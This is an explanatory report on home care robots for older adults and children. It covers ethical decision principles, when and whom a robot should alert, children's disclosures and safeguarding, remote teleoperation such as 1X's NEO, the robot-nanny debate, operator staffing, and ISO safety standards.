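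The Andersons' program learned, for Nao, the principle that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would mean failing to prevent harm or severely neglecting the patient's welfare. The Andersons assumed that the patient was a competent adult. Joan could reasonably object to this principle, because it lets the robot report a refusal that she is entitled to make. Hooker and Kim quote a stricter version, which allows a challenge only if the patient's decision is also not fully autonomous. This version would suit Joan better, but it would require the robot to judge her capacity.

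The Andersons tested their program's principles in four areas, including medication reminders, against the judgment of five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them worked on the project and agreed every time; without that ethicist, the figure is 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases used to train the program. A majority never disagreed with the program, but the ethicists differed most over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, the area closest to Joan's refusal.

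Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to learn from, and cite evidence that professionals' intuitions are not much better than other people's. The Andersons reply that a machine should not decide at all where ethicists disagree. This doesn't work well for calls, because a robot that doesn't decide whether to notify Peter in effect doesn't notify him. Robohub, an online robotics publication, objected that academics, engineers and lawmakers dominate such discussions, and surveyed its readers about an older woman, Annie, and her home robot. Asking future users is sensible, but the majority's answers don't show what Joan herself wants.

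EthEl also leaves out p. *GenEth* assigns the task of estimating how likely a harm is to another part of the robot. A doctor can tell the robot how dangerous a missed dose would be, but the robot still has to detect whether Joan missed it. EthEl's scores and the threshold rule therefore serve different purposes, and a care robot would need something like both.

### A governor for quarrels between patient and carer

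*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes a robot that is already in the room with a patient and carer and has to decide when to interrupt them. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so a carer may misread a blank face as indifference. Shim and Arkin wanted a robot to step in when either person's dignity was at risk. They adapted a "governor" that Arkin had designed to stop military robots from using unlawful lethal force.

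The governor turns readings from microphones, a camera and a pressure sensor in the patient's seat into true-or-false statements and checks them against six if-then rules, which Shim and Arkin based on clinical manuals. Four rules respond to a patient who yells, uses foul language, interrupts or goes quiet for too long. The fifth responds when the patient leaves the seat before the session ends, and the sixth responds when either person is at risk.

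To detect yelling, for example, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes. It intervenes if the patient's voice later stays a set amount above that average for a set time. Anyone can inspect such a rule, unlike the workings of a language model. But Parkinson's disease often makes a person's voice faint, so the robot could mistake a symptom for withdrawal. Another weakness is that five of the six rules cover only the patient's behaviour, and none triggers an intervention when the carer yells.

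Shim and Arkin later built the system with a colleague. According to Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor*, they showed videos of simulated interventions to people aged 60 or older and asked them in interviews whether the robot had responded appropriately. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* reports that planned changes included a less accusatory way of asking people to calm down and bodily measurements to detect emotions better. The interviews can't show whether the robot would calm anyone in a real quarrel, because watching a video is much easier than having a robot interrupt one's own argument.

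### What developers have built since

In later work, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*) have Nao choose among six actions: charging, reminding, engaging the patient, warning, notifying an overseer and looking for a task. The robot scores each action on seven duties. In their example, a reminder is due, and the robot gives it because reminding is the only action that honours its commitment. Warning lowers the autonomy score by 1 and notifying lowers it by 2, more than any other action. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report trying the approach in both a simulated and a real robot.

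ElliQ, a tabletop companion already in people's homes, can keep track of medicines on its own, notify a carer if its user feels unwell and offer to set up a call, according to Berlinger's *Building a Companion* (2026). ElliQ can't look at or manage the user's financial data, even if the user asks. A fixed limit like this is cruder than a learned principle, but the user can know about it in advance.

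### What dementia carers wanted to hear about

In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 people of the kind a robot would call. Each interview lasted an hour and covered disorientation, which is when someone loses track of the time, the place or who people are. The interviewees were four family carers, three professional carers, two dementia nurses, two mental health practitioners, two well-being and technology leads and an occupational therapist.

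Ten of the 14 participants stressed that a robot should involve a carer in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk or the robot faced uncertainty. They did not expect it to replace human judgement when the stakes were high. Six clearly preferred a prompt, direct notification, and one family carer wanted a phone call because it would signal urgency. How and when the robot should notify a carer would depend on the time of day and how disoriented the person was.

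Eight participants said that disorientation was a particular problem at night, when an unnecessary call also does the most harm. One mental health practitioner thought the best outcome would be for the robot to persuade the person to go back to bed without disturbing the carer. Seven participants said that a carer's tolerance strongly affects whether a household keeps using a system.

These wishes conflict if the robot is often uncertain, because phoning every time would soon exhaust the carer it is meant to relieve. The robot could phone only about possible danger, send a message about something that can wait an hour, and save the rest for a morning summary. Each channel has a different c, so each can have its own threshold. A note that Joan asked the time six times yesterday evening needs much less justification than a call at two.

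The robot should also not treat every confused remark as a problem to solve or report. In the interviews, carers often chose not to correct a disoriented person, because correction could cause anger or distress and might be forgotten within minutes. Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed nobody with dementia, and they acknowledge that carers may see things differently from the people they care for. Someone like Joan might want the robot to tell Peter far less than he would like.

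### From a question to a safe state

Suppose the robot hears a thud from Joan's bathroom at two in the morning. Joan has agreed in advance that it may call first her neighbour, who has a key, and then Peter. The times below are invented, and a real household would have to set its own with professional advice.

| Step | What the robot does | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | It says, "Joan, are you okay?" | She gives no clear answer within 30 seconds |
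| Repeat | It comes closer, turns on a light, asks louder and offers a button to press | She gives no clear answer within another 30 seconds |
| Notify | It phones the neighbour | The neighbour doesn't accept the call within a minute |
| Try a second contact | It phones Peter | Peter doesn't accept the call within a minute |
| Call emergency services | It gives the address, what it observed and how to get in | It can't get through, or help is on the way |
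| Enter the safe state | It stays nearby, keeps talking and keeps trying to reach people | A human takes over |

Repeating the question helps only if the robot does it differently the second time. If Joan has taken out her hearing aids, she will miss the same words twice, and the robot will learn little more from her second silence. A light or a tap on the door might get her attention.

The robot calls the neighbour before it calls Peter because she can be there in two minutes. It should tell her what it observed ("I heard a thud in the bathroom at two, and Joan hasn't answered") rather than say that Joan has fallen, which is only a guess. The neighbour can then judge the evidence herself.

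A call to emergency services needs a higher threshold because a needless one may delay help for someone else. If a needless ambulance does 20 units of harm and a needed one still averts 99, the threshold is about 17%. In Joan's case, p was 27% after she didn't respond, so the robot should call emergency services if it can't reach anyone nearby. It should skip the earlier steps if it sees a fire or heavy bleeding. An emergency operator may ask questions that the robot can't answer, so some households may prefer to have a staffed alarm centre make the call.

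An unanswered call gives the robot no new information about Joan, so it shouldn't take Peter's failure to ring back as a sign that the situation isn't serious. The robot should count a call as answered only when someone says or presses something that means "I'm dealing with this". Voicemail and a message marked as delivered don't count. If the person who responded hasn't arrived by an agreed time, the robot should start calling again. The first EthEl robot notified its overseer by e-mail, which might be enough for a late tablet but not for a fall at night.

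If the internet connection fails, the robot can't use it to report the failure. The robot should therefore send a short signal every few minutes to a service outside the house, which alerts someone when the signals stop. A router that restarts at night could cause more false alarms, so the service should send a message after a brief gap and phone only after a longer one. The robot also needs a second connection, such as a mobile one with its own battery. It should be able to ask Joan whether she is all right and phone the neighbour without using an online model, because Junca and Junca's monitor sometimes waited minutes for one to respond.

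Switching off is rarely the best safe state. A robot carrying hot tea should put it down first, and one supporting Joan on the stairs can't simply let go. If she is on the floor, the robot should not try to lift her unless it is designed and tested for lifting people, because it could make an injury worse. It can keep the light on and move out of the way of the people coming in. If Joan is at the front door on a cold evening, the safe state might be to let her go and send her location to the neighbour. She and Peter should choose the safe state beforehand, because a robot that locks the door whenever it can't reach anybody would confine her every time the phone network failed.

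A safe state is only a stopgap until someone arrives. If the robot is alone with Ada, who is four, and her father doesn't answer its call, it can stand still and talk to her, but it can't make the house safe for the next three hours. A household should not leave a robot in sole charge of a child without a plan for unanswered calls other than calling again.

### A child's secrets

This sequence assumes that the contacts will act in the dependant's interests and that telling them does little harm. Both assumptions may be wrong when a child confides in a robot.

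People sometimes confide in robots. Blake (2020) describes a nursing home near Paris where residents sometimes told a small robot called Zora secrets they would not otherwise share. In 2022, researchers at the University of Cambridge had a Nao robot ask 28 children aged 8 to 13 about their well-being. Some told the robot things they had not disclosed in the usual questionnaires. The study suggests that someone may tell a care robot about something serious before telling a person. It doesn't show how often a child would volunteer a secret at home, because the group was small and the robot asked questions that adults had prepared.

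Suppose Ben tells the robot that he wet the bed and asks it not to tell his father. Telling his father would prevent almost no harm, and it could make Ben less likely to confide in the robot again, much as false alarms make Peter less likely to answer. If Ben says an older boy is hurting him after school, the robot should make sure an adult finds out, but it should first offer to help Ben tell his father himself.

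The robot must never promise to keep everything secret. Under England's safeguarding guidance, school staff should not promise a child that they won't tell anyone about abuse, and a robot has no more reason to make that promise. Before Ben confides anything, the robot should tell him in simple words what it will pass on and to whom. A seven-year-old may forget this, so the robot should repeat it when a conversation turns serious.

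Chatbots already send some alerts of this kind. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. When its software detects a possible risk of self-harm, a small team of people reviews the case and alerts the parents if they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI has said that some alerts will be mistaken but that it would rather send them than stay silent, which in effect sets a low threshold.

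The human review is worth copying because it can stop some false alarms before they reach a family, but it means strangers may read what a child said in private. A care robot that hears everything in a home would give reviewers far more to read than a chatbot that receives typed messages. It would also have much younger users, who may say "I want to die" merely because they don't want a bath. Alerting a parent helps only if telling that parent is safe for the child.

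### When the guardian may be the danger

If a child says that his father hits him, the robot can't safely call the father. The next person on its contact list may be no safer, because the father probably chose that person too. The robot therefore needs at least one contact outside the family that the guardian can't remove, such as a child-protection service or a helpline with trained staff.

A robot that hears a child clearly describe abuse should pass the child's own words to a trained person. It should not investigate, because repeated or leading questions can change a young child's account, and the robot may not be able to tell whether the child is confused or frightened. The trained person can decide whether to speak to Ben, contact the authorities or wait. If the robot sees or hears violence happening, it should call emergency services straight away.

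Signs that the robot has only inferred are much weaker evidence. Most bruises on a seven-year-old have innocent causes, and the robot can't tell from camera footage whether an adult is assaulting a child or roughly pulling them away from a road. If one home in 1,000 had serious violence and the robot correctly flagged 90% of violent homes but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 1 in 57 flagged homes would be violent. Each mistaken report could bring investigators to an innocent family. GPT-3.5 was biased against some groups in Azeem and colleagues' tests, which suggests that robots might wrongly report some groups more often than others.

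People would expect a nursery worker to act if a child told her about abuse at home. If a robot does nothing when told the same thing, the child may come to believe that telling is pointless. The arguments against ever letting robots report guardians are that families might refuse to buy a robot that could, and that a violent parent could unplug it. Limiting reports to what a child says and to violence in progress would avoid most of the guesswork. An older child could also ask the robot to connect her to a helpline, which would leave the decision with her, though a four-year-old probably couldn't do this.

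Joan may need the same protection from Peter. He pays for the robot, but he would be the wrong person to receive its alerts if he were taking her money or frightening her. She should be able to name her own contact and speak to that person without Peter seeing a record of the call.

### An adult who says "Don't tell my son"

Usually Joan will have a more ordinary reason for secrecy. She slips in the bathroom, gets up with a sore elbow and tells the robot not to mention it to Peter, because he will start talking about care homes again. While she has capacity, whether to tell him is her decision, as it is with missed tablets. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, tells them they should usually respect such a refusal even when it leaves the patient, but nobody else, at risk of serious harm.

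The robot can still ask Joan whether she would like it to call the neighbour or a nurse, since she has ruled out only Peter and may be glad to talk to someone else. The answer changes if she has left the gas on in a block of flats, because that endangers other people. It may also change if she has hit her head and no longer knows where she is. The robot can then call a medical professional who can assess her capacity, without telling Peter.

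An advance agreement like the one about missed medicines would settle many of these cases. Hooker and Kim argue that interfering with someone's plans does not violate her autonomy if she has given informed consent. Joan could allow the robot to call an ambulance if she doesn't answer and to call Peter if she goes to hospital, but not to tell him about anything less serious. She must be able to change her mind, which makes it hard to know what the robot should do if she is confused one evening and withdraws a permission she gave when she was well. The robot should then ask a person she trusts to decide, rather than follow whichever instruction is more convenient for Peter.

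Her instructions also have to cover who can see the robot's records, as well as whom it calls. If Peter can open an app and see that the robot asked "Are you okay?" three times outside the bathroom at two in the morning, he will know about the fall even if the robot doesn't call him.

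## Supervision by parents, relatives and remote operators

A robot's call for help is useful only if the person who answers can do something about the danger, and that depends mostly on where they are. If Ben and Ada's father is in the kitchen with them, he can take a hot pan off the stove. If he is at work, he can only speak through the robot or find someone closer. The table compares four arrangements, with rough times that assume the person is paying attention.

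| Where the responsible human is | How fast the human can act | What the human can see |
|---|---|---|
| In the room | Within a second or two | The whole room, including what the robot's camera misses |
| Elsewhere in the home | Within about a minute of noticing something | Only what a monitor or the robot sends, though loud noises carry |
| Away, but watching through the robot | Within seconds to speak or move the robot, but minutes or hours to arrive | The camera's view |
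| Away and not watching, with the robot in sole charge | Only after the robot calls and somebody answers, and then minutes or hours to arrive | Nothing until the robot calls |

Strictly, the robot in the third row also has sole charge if nobody else is at home, since a person on a screen is not in the home. But someone watching may notice a danger the robot has missed. In the last row, nobody can correct the robot if it fails to call.

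Suppose Ada chokes on a grape. If her father is beside her, he can strike her on the back within seconds. If he is upstairs, he may hear nothing, because a choking child can be almost silent. A remote operator might see her clutch her throat, and could then shout for her father through the robot. If he is out, the operator can call an ambulance, but ambulances in England aim to reach the most urgent cases in seven minutes on average, and lack of oxygen can damage the brain in about four minutes.

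Joan's missed tablet is different, because Peter can phone her an hour later and help nearly as much as someone in the room could. A household should therefore choose its supervision arrangement based on the danger it might face that would need the quickest response, even if less urgent problems are far more common.

Having a robot also makes it tempting for parents to supervise less closely and move down the table. Parents who put a child in front of the television have to keep looking in, because the child gets restless. Sharkey and Sharkey expected robots to let parents stay away longer. One of their examples was PaPeRo, a robot from the Japanese company NEC that sent pictures of a child to a parent's phone or computer and let the parent steer it. They pointed out that a busy parent gains little from a robot that needs constant watching. Buyers would want it to watch the child by itself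 and call them only when something unusual happened, which is the arrangement in the last row.

### The dispute over robot nannies

The Sharkeys' main worry about leaving a robot in sole charge of a child was psychological. Their 2010 argument rests on attachment, the deep emotional bond that a baby forms with her main carer. A baby becomes securely attached when that carer notices her signals and responds to them promptly and suitably.

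Sharkey and Sharkey argued that small children will bond with a robot. When researchers put a humanoid called QRIO in a daycare centre for five months, children aged 10 to 24 months touched and hugged it more than a teddy bear, and came to treat it as a peer. A robot can respond to a child's signals, but its response may not suit the cause. For example, it might shake a rattle at a baby who is crying because she is hungry or because her foot is caught in a blanket. The Sharkeys concluded that a child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and might develop an attachment disorder.

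They supported this with research on human carers. Children of withdrawn or depressed mothers are more likely to have attachment problems. One study measured a stress hormone in children aged three to five in home daycare. Children whose carer was focused and responsive had levels similar to those of children whose mothers looked after them at home. Children in group care with less individual attention showed more stress.

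The closest thing to a test of an artificial parent is Harry Harlow's work in the 1950s, in which he raised baby monkeys with a substitute mother made from a wire frame covered in soft cloth. They clung to it when frightened and explored more bravely when it was there, but they also rocked themselves and behaved oddly with other monkeys. In a later experiment, monkeys developed more normally when the cloth mother swung from the ceiling. Monkeys that grew up with dogs did better still. This evidence partly helps the case for robots, because even a little movement improved a poor substitute and a robot can do far more than swing.

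None of this research involved a robot looking after a child, and Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledged that they had no direct experimental support. They objected to regular care provided entirely or almost entirely by robots, mainly for children up to five. But they thought a couple of hours a day with a robot was probably no more harmful than television.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, replied that such extreme care was unlikely. No company wants to be liable for harm to a child, so she expected makers to sell robots as toys, monitors or household appliances, labelled as needing parental supervision. She thought parents would find that a robot kept their child busy and would use it much as they use television. Somebody responsible would still have to be close enough to handle an emergency, but might get more done or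 look after more children without exhaustion.

Her prediction about labels has been fairly accurate. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), NEO's launch statement, offered chores, conversation and reminders and did not mention children. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) state in capital letters that the company's four-legged robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except as its documentation provides. Musk's remarks at Davos contradicted her prediction, but Tesla had no home robot on sale at the time.

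The Sharkeys feared that the robot would respond badly. Bryson worried instead that some children might come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people, and so bond less with parents and friends. This worry applies more the better the robot works. She also thought that a predictable companion might comfort some children and do them good.

In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied to Bryson and other commentators. They said they had deliberately chosen the extreme case, as engineers push a system until it breaks and then trace the fault back to its origin. They accepted that robots would probably enter homes as appealing toys with disclaimers, but this did not reassure them. They compared the disclaimers to a sign in a San Francisco shop in the 1980s, which said that the marijuana pipes on sale were only for tobacco. Another commentator,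 Blay Whitby, described how parents might begin with strict limits and gradually relax them under pressure from long working hours.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how parents will behave than about children. Bryson conceded that some parents would overuse robots, and nearly all the commentators opposed exclusive robot care. The Sharkeys' worst case will be rare if Bryson is right that most parents will stay close by, but Whitby thought a parent could reach it without ever deciding to.

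The commentators also disagreed about how much robot care is safe. One thought children over a year old would be unharmed because their main attachments had already formed. Another would let robots mind children aged about five and over who would otherwise be home alone. Two others thought even short periods with a robot could be worse than television, because a robot that responds encourages children to form a relationship with it. Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that nobody knew how many hours were safe, or at what ages.

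Researchers have not yet tested long-term care by a robot. The home studies of family robots described earlier lasted between four days and about a week, with parents around. A trial in which robots raised some of the children would be unethical, as the Sharkeys said. Researchers could instead follow families who already use robots and record how many hours the children spend with the robots, but parents who use a robot heavily may differ from other parents in many ways.

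### When leaving a child becomes neglect

The law in England and Wales sets no age at which a child may stay at home alone. The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 makes it an offence to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health, and prosecutors don't have to show that the child was harmed. Sharkey and Sharkey describe the case of R v Jasmin, in which two parents went to work and left their 16-month-old alone about three times, for up to three hours. There was no evidence of physical harm, but a court sentenced both parents to two years in prison.

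The Sharkeys thought prosecution would have been very unlikely if the same parents had stayed in another room with a baby monitor. Leaving a child with a robot falls between these two cases. The Sharkeys thought negligence would be difficult to prove if the parents could watch through the robot and reach the child within a couple of minutes, but courts would have to decide how much further away a parent could go. No such case had reached a court when the Sharkeys wrote.

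A robot is not a babysitter in law, so in a neglect case its presence would presumably matter only to the extent that it made harm less likely. A robot that can phone the fire brigade but can't carry a toddler out of the house does little to protect the child in a fire. The law may give less protection against emotional harm, which most worried the Sharkeys, because prosecutors will find neglect harder to prove as robots get better at preventing injuries, and a child's emotional problems can have many causes besides a robot.

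Joan may live alone because she is an adult, and leaving her alone is not in itself neglect. If she loses capacity, however, the Mental Capacity Act makes it an offence for anyone who has the care of her to wilfully neglect her. Peter could not assume that buying a robot had fulfilled his own duties.

### What people say they want, and how much they trust robots

In 2012, a Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission asked nearly 27,000 people in the European Union about robots, and 60 per cent said that robots should be banned from caring for children, older people and people with disabilities. The question put the three groups together, so it is unclear whether respondents objected more to robots caring for children or to robots caring for older people. Most respondents had never used a robot, and the survey is now 14 years old.

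In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked Americans a narrower question, about a robot that would look after an older person at home. About 41% were interested in one for themselves or a relative, and 59% were not. Nearly half said they would feel better about it if a human operator could monitor the robot remotely at all times. This survey is old too, but it suggests that part of the objection is to the lack of human supervision.

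People who say in a survey that they distrust robots may still rely on one in person. In 2016, researchers at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had just seen it lose its way. The experiment shows that seeing a robot make a mistake may not stop people trusting it. It can't show how many parents would leave a child with a robot, because the participants had only seconds to choose, while a parent has time to think.

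The Sharkeys found customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot that may show overtrust, with parents using it as a babysitter. The robot could move its head and arms, recognise faces and chat, but could not walk. One reviewer, who called herself a single executive mother, wrote that it kept her 18-month-old busy "for hours on end" and that she had found the child at one in the morning, asleep on the playroom floor around the robot. The Sharkeys could not check that the reviews were genuine, and other parents on the site criticised them harshly.

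### How NEO lets an operator into the home

1X's NEO is the most fully described example of remote operation in a home. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the robot probably cannot complete a task lasting more than 30 seconds on its own. The remote operators who take over are 1X employees in the United States, whom the company calls "Experts".

According to SMARTmania, the Expert can connect only after the owner has scheduled a session and then let the Expert in with a spoken command or through the phone app. The Expert sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about an adult's eye height, and steers with a virtual-reality headset. The light rings that serve as NEO's ears change colour while the Expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets the owner mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

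The lights matter because people can't tell from a robot's behaviour who is controlling it. Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections*, took a wheeled robot to six families' homes and steered it from a vehicle outside. The families knew that the researchers were recording and observing them, but not that a person was driving the robot. A coloured light helps only people who can see it and remember what it means. A four-year-old or a person with dementia would probably need the robot to say, "Maria from 1X is here now."

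The owner's consent also covers people who never gave their own, such as a visiting grandmother or a friend of Ben's. 1X employees can operate the robot, and 1X advertises that an owner can also monitor NEO through the app, or pilot it from anywhere in the world with the app and a headset. If Peter owned the NEO in his mother's house, he could drive it around her living room from his office. Joan should get the same light and the same chance to refuse when her son is the operator as when a 1X employee is.

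SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers even when it is working without an operator, and that 1X says it does not store this data there. The company also wants to use household data to improve its AI models, but owners can opt out. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that it neither builds profiles of users from this data nor sells it.

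Other people who handle a company's pictures can break its promises about them. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of people who had agreed to data collection. Workers in Venezuela, hired to label the pictures, shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The maker and the labelling firm both said this had broken their contracts.

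### Whether an operator could supervise a child

1X designed this system for chores, and some of its best protections would hinder childcare, where help may be needed without warning. If Ada climbs onto the worktop while her father is out, an Expert can't connect until he gives permission, and he may not know that he needs to. He could give permanent permission in advance, but then a stranger could look into his home at any time, which the booking system prevents.

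The robot could instead open the connection itself when it detected danger. This would protect privacy better than constant watching, but the operator would see only the dangers that the robot had noticed.

Blurring can also hide signs that a child is in danger. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes NEO as blurring faces, while SMARTmania describes it as blurring people. If NEO blurs only Ada's face, an operator can see that she is standing on a chair beside the stove, but would miss blue lips, a mouthful of tablets or an expression that shows whether she is playing or fighting. If NEO blurs her whole body, it may be hard to tell whether she is asleep on the rug or unconscious.

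Some supervision is possible without showing faces, as with Junca and Junca's heat camera. A blurred picture might also be enough to notice a fall or an open front door, but not to check that the man collecting Ada is her uncle. An operator who supervised a child would need a way to remove the blur in an emergency, and the guardian should be able to see afterwards who removed it and why.

Keeping the robot out of certain rooms involves the same trade-off. Parents would most likely forbid the bathroom, even though a small child can drown in the bath, and Joan would probably do the same, although she might fall there. A sensor that detects only water or a fall could provide some of the missing supervision without a camera.

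Even with a clear view, an operator can do only what the robot's body allows. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy, so an operator couldn't use it to take a kitchen knife from Ben. According to Fortune (2026), NEO runs for four hours on a charge and sometimes falls over. The connection can also fail. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. A robot that loses its operator near a toddler should stop safely and stay standing.

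1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and do not mention children, so they set no rule about leaving a child with the robot. Buyers must also accept separate terms of sale at the time of purchase, and parents should check those for such a rule before relying on the robot near a child.

### How many operators 100 homes would need

An opinion article in The Robot Report urges 1X to build its business on operators who work remotely through robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. Whether this could work for care depends partly on how many operators it would need.

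Suppose a company serves 100 homes, each home's robot calls an operator once every two hours, and a call lasts six minutes on average. The company receives 50 calls an hour, which take 300 minutes of work. Five operators could handle this only if they took no breaks and calls arrived evenly. Because calls arrive unevenly, the queue would keep growing, and the company would need more than five operators.

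Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, shows how much spare operator capacity is needed. It assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length.

| Operators on duty | Calls that have to wait | Average wait for those calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 17% | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 4% | 1 minute 12 seconds |

Even with ten operators, twice the minimum, about one call in 28 would have to wait. Waiting is acceptable when a robot can't find the laundry basket, but not when a child is choking, so operators would need to take urgent calls first. Calls would also be more frequent at certain times of day. If every family needed help twice as often between school and bedtime, ten operators would have no spare capacity during those hours.

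Staffing one remote operator's position day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Ten positions need 42 employees, not counting cover for holidays or illness. 1X rents out its NEO robot for $499 a month. At that price, 100 homes would bring in $49,900 a month, which is less than $1,200 for each employee, before the cost of the robots. The price is for a chore robot with booked sessions, and a care service with operators on duty day and night would have to charge much more or receive far fewer calls.

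Fewer calls would help most. If each robot asked for help once a day, the 100 homes would create only about 25 minutes of work an hour. A maker could reduce calls by improving the robot or by making it less ready to ask for help, and a customer comparing prices couldn't tell which it had done. A larger company would also need a smaller reserve for each home, because a busy moment in one home is more likely to coincide with a quiet one elsewhere.

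All these figures are for operators who only answer calls. If each operator watched one home continuously, the company would need 100 operators on duty, and it would save money only by paying them less than carers in the home. An operator who watched 20 homes at once would depend on software to identify which one needed attention.

### What it costs to be watched

Families in a study on another subject noticed that supervision also affects the person being supervised. After the home visits, Xu and colleagues invited 20 other families, with 27 children, to a laboratory furnished as a living room and a playroom, and family members split up between the two rooms. The robot connected ten of the families by video call, and for the other ten it recorded 30-second clips to share with the person in the other room. Each family tried one version in which they started the contact and another in which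 the robot appeared to start it, although a researcher controlled the robot throughout.

The researchers meant the robot to bring parents and children closer, but 14 families compared it to a security camera or a baby monitor. All ten families whose robot sent clips made this comparison, as did four of those who made calls. Most comparisons were favourable, because the parents could see how useful such a monitor would be. Eight families raised concerns about privacy. One father said that it felt as if "some sort of a being" was watching and assessing him, which he did not feel with a phone.

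Eleven families said that they had more control when they started contact themselves. Five of the ten families who made video calls found it disruptive when the robot started one, but none of the ten who used video clips said this about recordings. Several of those ten liked the robot to record on its own because it caught moments they would have missed. Because a recording can pass almost unnoticed, the robot that families find easiest to live with may also collect the most data about them.

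Some children contacted their parents repeatedly, and others refused most requests to share a clip. Older children seemed more sensitive to monitoring and to recording they had not asked for. Xu and colleagues recommend "negotiated visibility", in which parents and children work out together what the robot may show, when and to whom. The robot would make it obvious when it was recording, and a child could pause it, turn it away or refuse.

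Letting the child control recording works well for a clip of piano practice, but less well for safety, because a child who is about to climb out of a window has a reason to pause the camera. A family could give the child control over ordinary recording and keep a simpler sensor running for a few serious dangers, such as an open upstairs window. The parents could shorten the list of dangers as the child got older. The study can't show whether children would accept this, since each family spent only about an hour and a half in the laboratory, and 12 of the 20 families had household incomes of at least $150,000.

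A baby monitor becomes intrusive as a child grows up because, unlike a baby, a ten-year-old knows that someone may be listening. He may stop singing to himself or telling a friend what he really thinks. Likewise, if Joan knows that Peter can look in whenever he likes, she may dress for the camera at breakfast and stop talking to her late husband's photograph. She may still think the camera is worth having because it could bring help after a fall, provided that she made the choice and can close it when she wants to be alone.

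## Testing a robot before it is used for care

How closely a family must watch a care robot depends on how often it goes wrong, and this should be measured before the robot is left with a young child. A maker can test the robot's body on dummies, its decisions on written or filmed cases, and both together in real homes. A robot can do well in one of these tests and badly in another, so a buyer needs to know which ones it has passed.

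### Physical safety

The main safety standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), published by ISO, an international federation of national standards bodies. It covers mobile servant robots, which move around and handle objects; physical assistant robots, which support or strengthen a person's body; and robots that carry people. Makers work through a list of hazards, from batteries and noise to collisions, and reduce each risk to an acceptable level. If a robot's arm could trap a finger, for example, a maker might widen the gap, add a sensor that stops the arm, and put a warning in the manual.

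The ISO standard excludes toys, robots that their makers sell as medical devices, and several other kinds of robot, including any that travel faster than 20 km/h. It therefore does not cover the talking bear and rabbit that PIRG tested, although small children are more likely to encounter a toy like that than a humanoid robot.

The standard is weakest on the people who most need care. In 2014 there were no complete, internationally recognised data on how hard a robot can bump into someone without causing pain or injury. ISO wrote that future editions might include fuller figures for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women. A bump that a man of 40 barely notices could knock over a woman of 85, and a toddler's head may be level with a robot's gripper. Researchers can't test these limits on children, so they have to estimate them from dummies, accident records and computer models.

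In a companion report, ISO (2020) describes how to test such robots. Testers measure noise, surface temperature and the force of a collision, using artificial tissue in place of a person's. They make the robot brake, turn and accelerate on slopes, drive over steps and gaps, and stop before an obstacle or a drop. They also check that the robot stays safe when a wireless control loses its connection, which matters for any robot with a remote operator.

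Only one of the methods concerns how reliable the robot's own decisions are, and it tests whether the robot can identify objects. A robot could pass by recognising Joan's walking frame and still put it away where she can't reach it.

The manufacturer chooses which tests to run, based on its own risk assessment. ISO warned in 2020 that few people had tried or evaluated the test methods. There were too few test facilities for laboratories to compare their results formally, so ISO advised users to apply the tests with care. A manufacturer's claim to have tested its robot "to ISO 13482" is therefore much more useful if it publishes the list of tests and the results.

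If the power fails, a humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall on whoever is beside it, while a robot with a wide wheeled base usually stays upright. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses this danger, though ISO is working on one. He proposes that some standards bodies define how to measure a robot's stability and others define how it should behave when it starts to fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that key safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

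Two other standards are relevant to care robots. UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers service, education and entertainment robots, and mainly addresses hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury. IEC 63310 sets performance criteria for robots that help people live independently in connected homes. A performance test can show that a robot delivers a reminder on time, but it cannot show that the robot should accept Joan's refusal.

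### What the revision of ISO 13482 changes

Work on a second edition began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. National bodies voted on a draft in 2024, and ISO registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed that draft as being in the approval phase and the 2014 edition as the current one.

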